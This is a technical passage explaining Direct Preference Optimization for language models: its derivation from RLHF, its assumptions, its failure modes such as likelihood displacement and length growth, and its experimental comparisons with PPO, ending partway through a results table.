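The fourth column adds up to $Z = 1.859$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the optimal probabilities. B and C have equal rewards, so their probabilities stay in the ratio 3 to 2. A policy that always wrote A would get the full reward of 1, but its divergence from the reference would be 0.69 nats, so it would score 0.31. That is worse than the 0.5 that the reference scores with no training. The optimal policy scores 0.62, which equals $\log Z$, as expected.

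### From the policy back to the reward

$Z$ is easy to compute with three responses. But GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{235}$ strings of 50 tokens, and the reference model gives nearly all of them some probability, so there are too many terms to sum. Estimating $Z$ by sampling also takes a lot of compute.

DPO avoids it by taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward:

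$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

This is the same equation rearranged, so it holds for every response. In the example, adding $\log Z=0.62$ to the log-ratios of 0.38, −0.62 and −0.62 gives back the rewards of 1, 0 and 0.

$Z$ is still there, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so $Z$ cancels. If $h^*(y)$ stands for the log-ratio of response $y$ in the formula above, what remains is

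$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h^*(y_w)-h^*(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

For A and B, the difference between the log-ratios is $0.38-(-0.62)=1$, which equals the true reward gap, so people should choose A over B about 73% of the time. For B and C the difference is 0, so people should choose each half the time.

We don't know $\pi^*$, but we do have people's choices. The last step puts the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$. Each response's score is then the implicit reward,

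$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Training looks for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, which means minimising the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

It is the loss for training a reward model, except that the score comes from the log-ratio instead of an extra output layer.

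So DPO does fit a reward model, in a sense, but the policy also serves as that model. If we put the implicit reward into the formula for the best policy, the result is $\pi_\theta$ itself. Fitting the reward to the comparisons therefore also gives us its optimal policy, and we don't need reinforcement learning to find it.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function is equivalent to one of this form, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. They treat two reward functions as equivalent, and put them in the same family, if they differ only by a constant for each prompt, because adding such a constant changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Each family contains exactly one member that is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, the one for which $Z$ equals 1. In the example, rewards of (1, 0, 0) and (101, 100, 100) belong to the same family, and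 its representative is (0.38, −0.62, −0.62).

### What training looks like

```
compute the reference model's log-probability for every response in the dataset
for each batch of preference pairs:
    compute the policy's log-probability for every chosen and rejected response
    subtract the reference's log-probabilities to get the log-ratios
    margin = beta × (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected)
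    loss = average of −log(sigmoid(margin))
    take one gradient step on the policy
```

By the earlier estimate for networks with 7 billion parameters, DPO needs 126 gigabytes of memory for the policy and the reference model, half of what PPO needs for its four networks. Computing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance, as above, reduces this to 112 gigabytes, the same as SFT. By default, Rafailov and colleagues used a batch size of 64, a learning rate of one millionth and a $\beta$ of 0.1.

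DPO's loss is an ordinary classification loss, and the program that minimises it is much closer to SFT than to PPO. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) classes DPO broadly as offline reinforcement learning, but this is a difference in terminology.

Other researchers were dropping reinforcement learning at about the same time. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) describes several of their methods. SLiC-HF requires the chosen response's log-probability to exceed the rejected one's by a fixed margin, and adds an SFT term to keep the text sensible. RRHF ranks several responses by their average log-probability per token, but still uses a reward model to decide the order. Neither loss contains a reference model. DPO differs from these methods because its loss is derived from the objective that RLHF was already maximising.

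Using the policy as its own reward model may make the scores less reliable. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared these implicit reward models with ordinary ones. The two kinds can share the same data, loss and starting model, and differ only in how they compute the score. The implicit ones tended to generalise worse, especially to unfamiliar kinds of data, because they relied more on superficial cues from particular tokens.

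### The gradient and its weight

For one preference pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

Training steps in the opposite direction to the gradient, so the bracket makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It is the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the wrong choice. (The appendix of the DPO paper swaps the two responses in this weight; the formula in its main text is the correct one.)

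In one example pair with $\beta=0.1$, training has made the chosen response about 7 times as likely as it was under the reference model (a log-ratio of +2) and the rejected response about a twentieth as likely (a log-ratio of −3). The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The model gives the human's choice a probability of 0.62, the loss is 0.47 and the weight is 0.38. The table compares this pair with others.

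| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| +20 | −30 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Every pair starts in the top row because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model. After that, as in reward model training, pairs in the wrong order change the policy more, and pairs in the right order by a large margin barely change it.

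The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model mostly repeated the word "when". A log-probability has no lower limit, so without a weight the model can keep improving its score by making rejected responses less likely, even if this makes the rest of its text worse.

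The coefficient $\beta$ still controls how close the policy stays to the reference model, as it did in the KL penalty, though less visibly. If people choose one of two responses 73% of the time, the margin that fits their choices is 1. Reaching that margin takes a gap of 10 nats between the log-ratios at $\beta=0.1$ but only 2 nats at $\beta=0.5$, so a larger $\beta$ lets the policy fit the same preferences while staying closer to the reference model.

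### Why DPO needs no baseline

Rafailov and colleagues also use the derivation to argue that DPO avoids a source of instability in PPO. The best policy minimises its divergence from $\pi^*$. Written as a reward to maximise, that is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This is RLHF's objective with $\beta\log Z(x)$ subtracted. The extra term depends only on the prompt, so it acts as a baseline. *Direct Preference Optimization* calls it the soft value function of the reference policy. It resembles a critic's prediction before the first token, but it gives more weight to the better responses. In the three-response example, the reference policy's average reward is 0.5 and the best reward is 1. The soft value is 0.51 at $\beta=10$, 0.62 at $\beta=1$, and 0.93 at $\beta=0.1$, where the policy is freer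 to favour A.

The soft value is an especially good baseline near the optimum. Under the optimal policy with $\beta=1$, A gets a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.38, while B and C each get 0 plus a bonus of 0.62. All three totals equal the soft value, 0.62, so subtracting it leaves zero whichever response the model samples, and the gradient estimate has no noise.

In PPO, a critic must learn this quantity, or developers must approximate it, for instance with the score of a human-written response to the same prompt. DPO needs neither because its implicit reward already has the quantity subtracted. A simpler reason is that DPO doesn't sample responses during training, so there is no sampling noise for a baseline to reduce. Each update compares two responses to the same prompt, so anything that depends only on the prompt cancels.

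The connection with value functions also works token by token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that for the optimal policy

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

where $V^*$ is the soft value of a partial response. The right-hand side has the same form as the residual in generalised advantage estimation, which measures how much a token changed the forecast. Added up over a response, the values cancel except for the one at the start, $V^*(s_0)=\beta\log Z(x)$, and this cancels between the two responses in a pair. A perfectly trained DPO model would thus hold a critic's judgement of every token in its own probabilities, although people only ever compared whole responses. With a limited number of comparisons, how the credit divides among the tokens depends on how the network generalises.

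### What the equivalence assumes

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy under four conditions, none of which holds exactly in practice.

DPO assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn this into a test: for any three responses, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must add up to zero. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each with log-odds of 1, then they must prefer A to C 88% of the time, with log-odds of 2. If the real figure is 73%, no set of scores fits, even though everyone could agree that A is best and C is worst. A larger model doesn't help, because the problem lies in the preferences. RLHF makes the same assumption when it trains a Bradley–Terry reward model, so this condition doesn't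 favour either method.

The policy must also be able to represent $\pi^*$. The derivation minimised over every possible distribution, as if training could set each response's probability separately. A language model has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the policy can't represent $\pi^*$, DPO settles on the closest reward the policy can express, and which reward is closest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. RLHF instead looks for the best policy the network can represent, under whatever reward model it has.

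Third, the data must cover the responses that matter. Suppose the dataset for the three-response example contains only comparisons between B and C, which people like equally. DPO's loss is then at its minimum whenever the probabilities of B and C are in the ratio 3 to 2. The reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C satisfy this, but so do 0, 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.99, 0.006 and 0.004, because the loss does not depend on A's probability. A reward model trained on the same comparisons would have no more information about A's quality, but RLHF would still sample A and penalize the policy for any change in its probability.

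Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, made this difference precise for data drawn from the reference model. DPO's guarantee requires that no candidate policy make any response more than a fixed number of times likelier than the reference does. For online RLHF, such a limit on policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference is enough, because RLHF measures that divergence on the policy's own samples and can keep it small.

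The choice of reference model also matters because of coverage. The derivation works with any reference, but the pairs should come from a model close to it. When Rafailov and colleagues used a public dataset whose source model was unavailable, they first fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used that as the reference.

Finally, training has to reach the minimum, with enough data for that minimum to reflect people's true preferences. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO do equally well with unlimited data, exact optimisation, and reward and policy networks that can represent the right answers. Real runs stop before reaching the minimum, as Ziegler and colleagues' PPO runs did. Because the two methods approach it differently, they can stop at quite different policies.

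Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose the further condition that the best RLHF policy gives the preferred response in each pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Otherwise, they argue, the two methods pursue different objectives. Their concern arises because DPO's loss depends on log-ratios, not on the probabilities themselves. Suppose the reference model's log-probabilities are −40 for the chosen response in the earlier pair and −30 for the rejected one. With log-ratios of +2 and −3, the policy's log-probabilities are −38 and −33. DPO treats the pair as correctly ordered, though the policy is still about 150 times as likely to write the rejected response.

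But RLHF would do the same. If people choose the first response 62% of the time, the true reward gap is 0.5, and at $\beta=0.1$ the best policy shifts the gap between the log-probabilities by 5 nats, from −10 to −5, which is exactly the gap this policy has. The rearranged formula for the reward holds whichever response the best policy favours, so the derivation doesn't need the extra condition. Yang and colleagues themselves note that RLHF's optimum can favour the rejected response, as a compromise between the reward and the KL penalty. Their example does show that matching RLHF's objective doesn't guarantee a policy that usually writes what people prefer.

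### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task where they could measure the true reward. GPT-2 large, after SFT on film reviews, had to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. An automatic classifier supplied both the preference labels and the final scores. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which gave six pairs per opening. They did 22 runs in total of DPO, PPO and simpler methods, with different settings, and recorded the average reward and the KL divergence every 100 steps.

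DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain the whole gap. PPO was worse at optimising the objective, at least with these settings, despite normalised rewards, extra tuning and batches of 1,024 responses intended to improve its results.

The next test was Reddit summarisation, with the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. Both methods did best at a sampling temperature of 0, where DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%. At high temperatures PPO's results could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. DPO also beat the best result from best-of-$n$ sampling,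 with almost no tuning of $\beta$.

GPT-4 judged the summaries with two prompts. The simple one asked which summary better covered the important points, and the other also asked for concision. Twenty-five volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, then checked GPT-4's verdicts. The table shows how often each method's summaries beat those of PPO at temperature 0.

| Method | Human judgements | Humans | GPT-4, concise prompt | GPT-4, simple prompt |
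|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 54% | 47% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 32% | 27% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 199 | 17% | 12% | 13% |

People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time, but that figure could easily be off by 6 points even if all 272 judgements were independent. Most of the summary pairs had two judges, so the error is probably larger. GPT-4's choices depended on the prompt, and with the simple one it chose PPO's summaries more often. The researchers used the concise prompt for their main results because it came closer to the volunteers' choices and because, with the simple prompt, GPT-4 chose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. With the concise prompt, GPT-4 agreed with a volunteer on 67% of individual DPO comparisons, about as often as two volunteers agreed with each other (65%).

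The same policies also summarised news articles, which neither had seen in training. At temperature 0, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. At 0.25 the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO did better even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts, which DPO cannot use and which might have helped PPO with new material. This was only one dataset, and GPT-4 usually preferred the reference summaries to those from either method.

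The dialogue test included no working PPO model. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations. They tried a publicly available PPO model for the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the original Pythia-2.8B. As a rough substitute for PPO, they generated 128 responses to each prompt and kept the one a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this method, which requires much more computation, and was the only computationally efficient method whose responses GPT-4 preferred to the chosen responses in the dataset. The test therefore provides little evidence about how DPO compares with a well-run PPO.

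GPT-4 was not always a reliable judge of these conversations either. One prompt asked for 7 plus 2. The DPO model correctly answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 preferred the dataset's chosen response, "11", which it wrongly called correct.

These experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters, while OpenAI had already applied PPO to one with 175 billion. Rafailov and colleagues left larger models to future work. They also noticed that the dialogue model's win rate fell slightly late in training, and asked whether this was over-optimisation, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit.

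## What can go wrong in DPO training?

The late drop in the dialogue model's win rate was an early hint that the DPO loss can fall without the model improving. Researchers have since found several ways this can happen, some of which follow directly from the form of the loss.

### The chosen response can become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. In the earlier example pair, these were +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 have the same gap of 5 nats, so they give the same loss and the same weight. But in the second case, the chosen response is about 150 times less likely than under the reference model. Both responses have lost probability, so other responses must have gained it.

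*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and reproduces it in a very simple setting. The models had to indicate in one token whether they agreed with a statement. After SFT on the preferred answers, each model was trained with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives averages over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen, before | At its lowest | Notable gains |
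|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Yes, yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, no, never |

A shift in probability from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes", which means the opposite of both.

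The cause is in the model's last layer. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector, and the model turns the text so far into another vector. The dot product of the two is the token's score, which determines its probability. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. This raises the score of every token whose vector points that way, and another token's score may rise more than the score of "No". In the following invented example, the first number in each vector measures how negative a word is and the second measures how plain it is.

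| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never | (2, 0) | −2 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), which points away from negative words in general. The step succeeds by DPO's measure because it makes "No" about 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times.

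For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the sums of those vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\langle s^+,s^-\rangle-\|s^+\|^2$$

They trained models on sets of 512 preference pairs, grouped by score. The chosen responses' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The amount of text the two responses shared did not predict the change.

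Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write pairs of responses to unsafe prompts, marked refusals as better, and trained each model with DPO on its own pairs. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of the other, and harmful answers became more likely. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on test prompts. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain these falls.

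Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards raising the chosen response's probability, prevented the fall. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores worked better, raising refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that refusals fell again.

A fall in the chosen responses' probability is not always harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, so those responses resemble the model's own samples. Any policy that differs from the reference, even the optimal one, gives those samples a lower log-probability on average. In the three-response example from the derivation, the best policy's log-ratios average −0.12 over the reference model's responses. In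 the paper's experiments on summarising Reddit posts, quality rose at first as the chosen responses became less likely, and declined only past a certain point. Displacement is most worrying when the chosen and rejected responses are alike and a response with the opposite meaning would be dangerous, as with refusals.

### Probability can move to responses outside the data

The data may contain no information about the responses that gain probability. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an example with three responses but only one comparison, in which a person prefers A to B.

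| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One that minimises DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF's best | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO can raise the probability of a response that the reference policy would never produce. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B equal probability and a third response, C, zero probability, and the only training comparison prefers A to B. If the trained policy gives A probability $a$ and B probability $b$, DPO's loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$. The loss reaches its minimum when $b$ is 0 and $a$ is positive, even if C gets most of the probability. RLHF's optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor, so it gives C zero probability.

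Xu and colleagues use this to prove that every policy RLHF can reach by fitting a reward model to the data and then optimising it exactly also minimises DPO's loss, but that RLHF cannot reach some of the policies that minimise DPO's loss. So if RLHF can exploit an error in the reward model and end up at a bad policy, DPO can end up at the same policy or at other bad ones.

The second half of the theorem depends on the zero in the table. A language model gives every string some probability, and DPO's derivation requires the reference model to do so. Suppose C's reference probability is one in a million instead. With $\beta=0.1$, a policy that writes C 90% of the time is then RLHF's best policy for a reward model that scores C about 1.5 points above A. That reward model fits the data perfectly because the data contains no comparisons involving C. When the reference model gives every string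 some probability, RLHF and DPO allow exactly the same policies, provided the reward model and policy can represent anything.

PPO and DPO still choose among those policies differently. PPO moves towards C only if the reward model overrates it enough to outweigh the KL penalty. DPO's loss does not depend on C's probability.

Stopping before the minimum therefore does not help by itself. But training may not reach a bad policy even if the loss permits it. If every response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged, and in this example C's probability would shrink. C's probability can grow only if the responses share parameters, as they do in any real network and as "Yes" did with "No" and "Never".

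Small experiments confirm that DPO can make responses outside its training data more likely. Xu and colleagues trained networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, using a dataset that covered only some pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 under the reference model to 0.23. The reward model used for PPO also overrated such responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. DPO and two related losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the two in the data became less likely.

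Collecting comparisons of the policy's current outputs could fix this, but that requires sampling during training, which DPO was meant to avoid.

### One-sided preferences cancel the KL restraint

Even for responses that people have compared, $\beta$ can fail to keep the policy close to the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider two responses, A and B, where everyone prefers A. The Bradley–Terry model can represent a unanimous preference only as an infinite reward gap. Dividing that gap by $\beta$ leaves it infinite, so the optimal policy never writes B, however large $\beta$ is.

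People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small sample of them often does. If 80% of people prefer A and three people label the pair, all three choose A about half the time. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. With a larger $\beta$, the policy has to move less to reach a given margin, but the loss on these pairs always falls as the margin widens.

In theory, the optimal reward gap in RLHF is also infinite. In practice, developers regularise reward models and stop training them early, so the gaps stay finite. With a gap of 3 and $\beta=1$, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by only about 20. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is important in keeping RLHF policies close to the reference model, and that DPO lost this effect by removing the reward model.

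They trace the problem to the use of log-odds. In log-odds, raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of winning itself, minus the KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so the possible gain is limited. If $h_\theta(y)$ is the log-ratio of response $y$ between the policy in training and the reference model, the resulting loss is

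$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right]$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the target gap between the log-ratios is 5 nats, and the loss penalises overshooting as much as falling short. Conflicting labels for a pair pull the gap in opposite directions, so the best gap is smaller. The table compares the two losses for a single pair with many labels.

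| People who choose A | DPO's best gap, β = 0.1 | IPO's best gap, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 nats | 0 nats |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 88% | 20 | 3.8 |
| 95% | 30 | 4.5 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both losses on three responses, with one comparison per pair and one response winning both of its comparisons. DPO learned to always choose that response at every regularization strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when regularization was strong. DPO also drives the probability of a response that never wins towards zero. This matters in practice because many responses in a real dataset appear only once.

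IPO limits the gap but doesn't fix the two problems described earlier. At $\beta=0.1$, log-ratios of −5 and −10 meet its target exactly, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO as well. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO controls only the ratio between two responses' probabilities, so both probabilities can still drift. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution if the comparisons cover every response the policy can write. Their appendix gives an example with infinitely many solutions, in which one of three responses is never compared. The comparisons used to train a language model never come close to covering every response it can write.

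Using the same target for every preference pair is also a weakness. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that this pushes near-tied responses too far apart and limits the separation when one response is clearly better. The paper's method treats pairs differently by bringing back a reward model.

### The policy may be unable to express the right reward

More data would fix errors caused by small samples, but not errors caused by the policy's limited number of parameters. As the previous section explained, DPO fits the closest reward the policy can express, and which reward is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Gopalan and colleagues show how badly this can go, even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

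Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities in proportion to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts with equal probabilities and can make A more likely only by making B less likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A to C, so DPO raises $\theta$ to fit their choices, which makes B less likely even though it is the best response. The approximate results for $\beta=1$ are below.

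| | True reward | Start | DPO | RLHF with accurate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 33% | 67% | 9% |
| B | 2 | 33% | 9% | 66% |
| C | 0 | 33% | 24% | 25% |
| Average reward | | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.42 |

DPO reverses the order of A and B and leaves the average reward lower than before training. DPO would move in the right direction if most comparisons were between A and B. RLHF with accurate rewards does not have this problem.

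RLHF isn't always the safer choice, however. Shi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true rewards but the policy model can't represent the optimal policy. DPO does at least as well as RLHF if the policy model can represent the optimal policy but the reward model can't represent the true rewards. This second case could arise when the reward model is much smaller than the policy model, as in InstructGPT.

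Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, adds a trainable correction to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. The corrections can fit preferences that the policy cannot. Without a limit, they would fit all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing, so a penalty restricts them to changes in reward that would leave RLHF's best policy roughly the same. In the example, the permitted corrections raise A and B equally. Correcting both by 1.5 leaves rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can fit exactly by favouring B. The policy still moves only about half as far in $\theta$ as RLHF's, because the method relies on an approximation that is accurate only when $\beta$ is large.

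Gopalan and colleagues also compared AuxDPO with earlier fixes, including DPOP, which penalises the policy when a chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question.

| Training pairs | Before | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General preferences | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
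| Made from the test's other questions | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

All three repairs did better than DPO here, and by much more when the training data differed from the test data. The older two, IPO and DPOP, had a less consistent advantage on other measures. On a benchmark that tests whether a model ranks the better of two responses higher, each improved two smaller models less than plain DPO did when the training and test pairs came from the same source. AuxDPO still improved them most. These tests come from the paper that introduced AuxDPO, and its main results give no separate figures for refusals or response length.

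### Over-optimisation and longer answers

DPO policies still over-optimise, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model.

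Runs with a weak restraint on moving away from the reference model often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model did worst, moving far from its reference and declining almost at once. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or none. This is the best evidence for IPO on language models, and it fits the argument that a finite target restores the restraint.

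The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO also described these results well, but a quadratic in the same distance, the form they used for best-of-$n$ sampling, fitted about equally well. The match therefore does not show that over-optimisation has the same cause in PPO and DPO. With PPO, the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. DPO never scores new responses during training, and Rafailov and colleagues instead attribute its over-optimisation to the fact that many policies fit the data equally well, including some that favour responses outside it.

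The decline is hard to detect from training metrics. Within each model size, the win rate had no clear relationship with either the loss or how often the preferred response had the higher implicit reward. Developers therefore have to generate responses and judge them to know when to stop training.

One visible symptom is that responses get longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which people slightly favoured longer responses. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogues, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in Reddit summaries. Models trained with DPO wrote responses about twice as long on average, well outside the range of the data, and a smaller $\beta$ made them even longer.

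Park and colleagues fixed this by subtracting $\alpha$ points of reward per token and repeating DPO's derivation. The new loss adds $\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)$ to the margin, where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the chosen response is 50 tokens longer, the pair starts with a margin of 0.5 instead of 0, so its weight in training falls from 0.50 to 0.38. If it is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. The policy therefore learns less from pairs where length could explain the choice.

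This regularisation made responses much shorter without significantly changing win rates. The regularised models' win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries than those of ordinary DPO models that wrote equally short responses. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead reduces the influence of length on the responses' likelihoods, which shortened outputs by 10–40% while improving performance.

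Controlling length did not stop over-optimisation, though. When Rafailov and colleagues added the length term from Park and colleagues, the win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been worse. Length is only one of the features a policy can exaggerate, but it is easy to learn, and the smallest model's implicit rewards depended on it most.

### No separate reward model to test or reuse

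A reward model is also useful outside PPO. Developers can test it on new comparisons before any policy trains on it. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, tested theirs on summaries in which they had swapped people's roles. Developers can also use a reward model to pick the best of several responses, filter data, or train another policy with a different $\beta$. DPO produces no separate reward model, so changing $\beta$ means training again on the comparisons.

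The implicit reward can partly replace a reward model. Anyone with the policy and the reference model can compute the log-ratio for a new response and rank it against others. But this requires running two language models instead of one reward model, and implicit rewards tend to generalise worse, as described in the previous section.

Implicit rewards are also poor at checking the policy they come from. They are highest for responses that the policy is much more likely to write than the reference model is. If DPO has moved probability to a bad response outside the data, that shift also raises the response's implicit reward. A separate reward model, a person or another judge is needed to catch the mistake.

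## Does DPO perform as well as PPO, and what explains the difference?

DPO beat PPO in the small experiments of 2023. In 2024, two groups were more careful with PPO, and both found that it outperformed DPO, though one found a large gap and the other a small one. Later experiments suggest that much of the gap depends on which responses the policy trains on. DPO can do about as well as online reinforcement learning when it trains on fresh responses from the current policy.

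### The comparisons of 2024

Xu and colleagues, who devised the three-response counterexample in the previous section, noticed that ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO while DPO led on academic benchmarks. They asked whether researchers were running PPO badly. They started with an ordinary PPO program that used batches of 64 responses. One after another, they normalised the advantages, enlarged the batches, and slowly updated the reference model using a running average of the policy's weights.

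| Training | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
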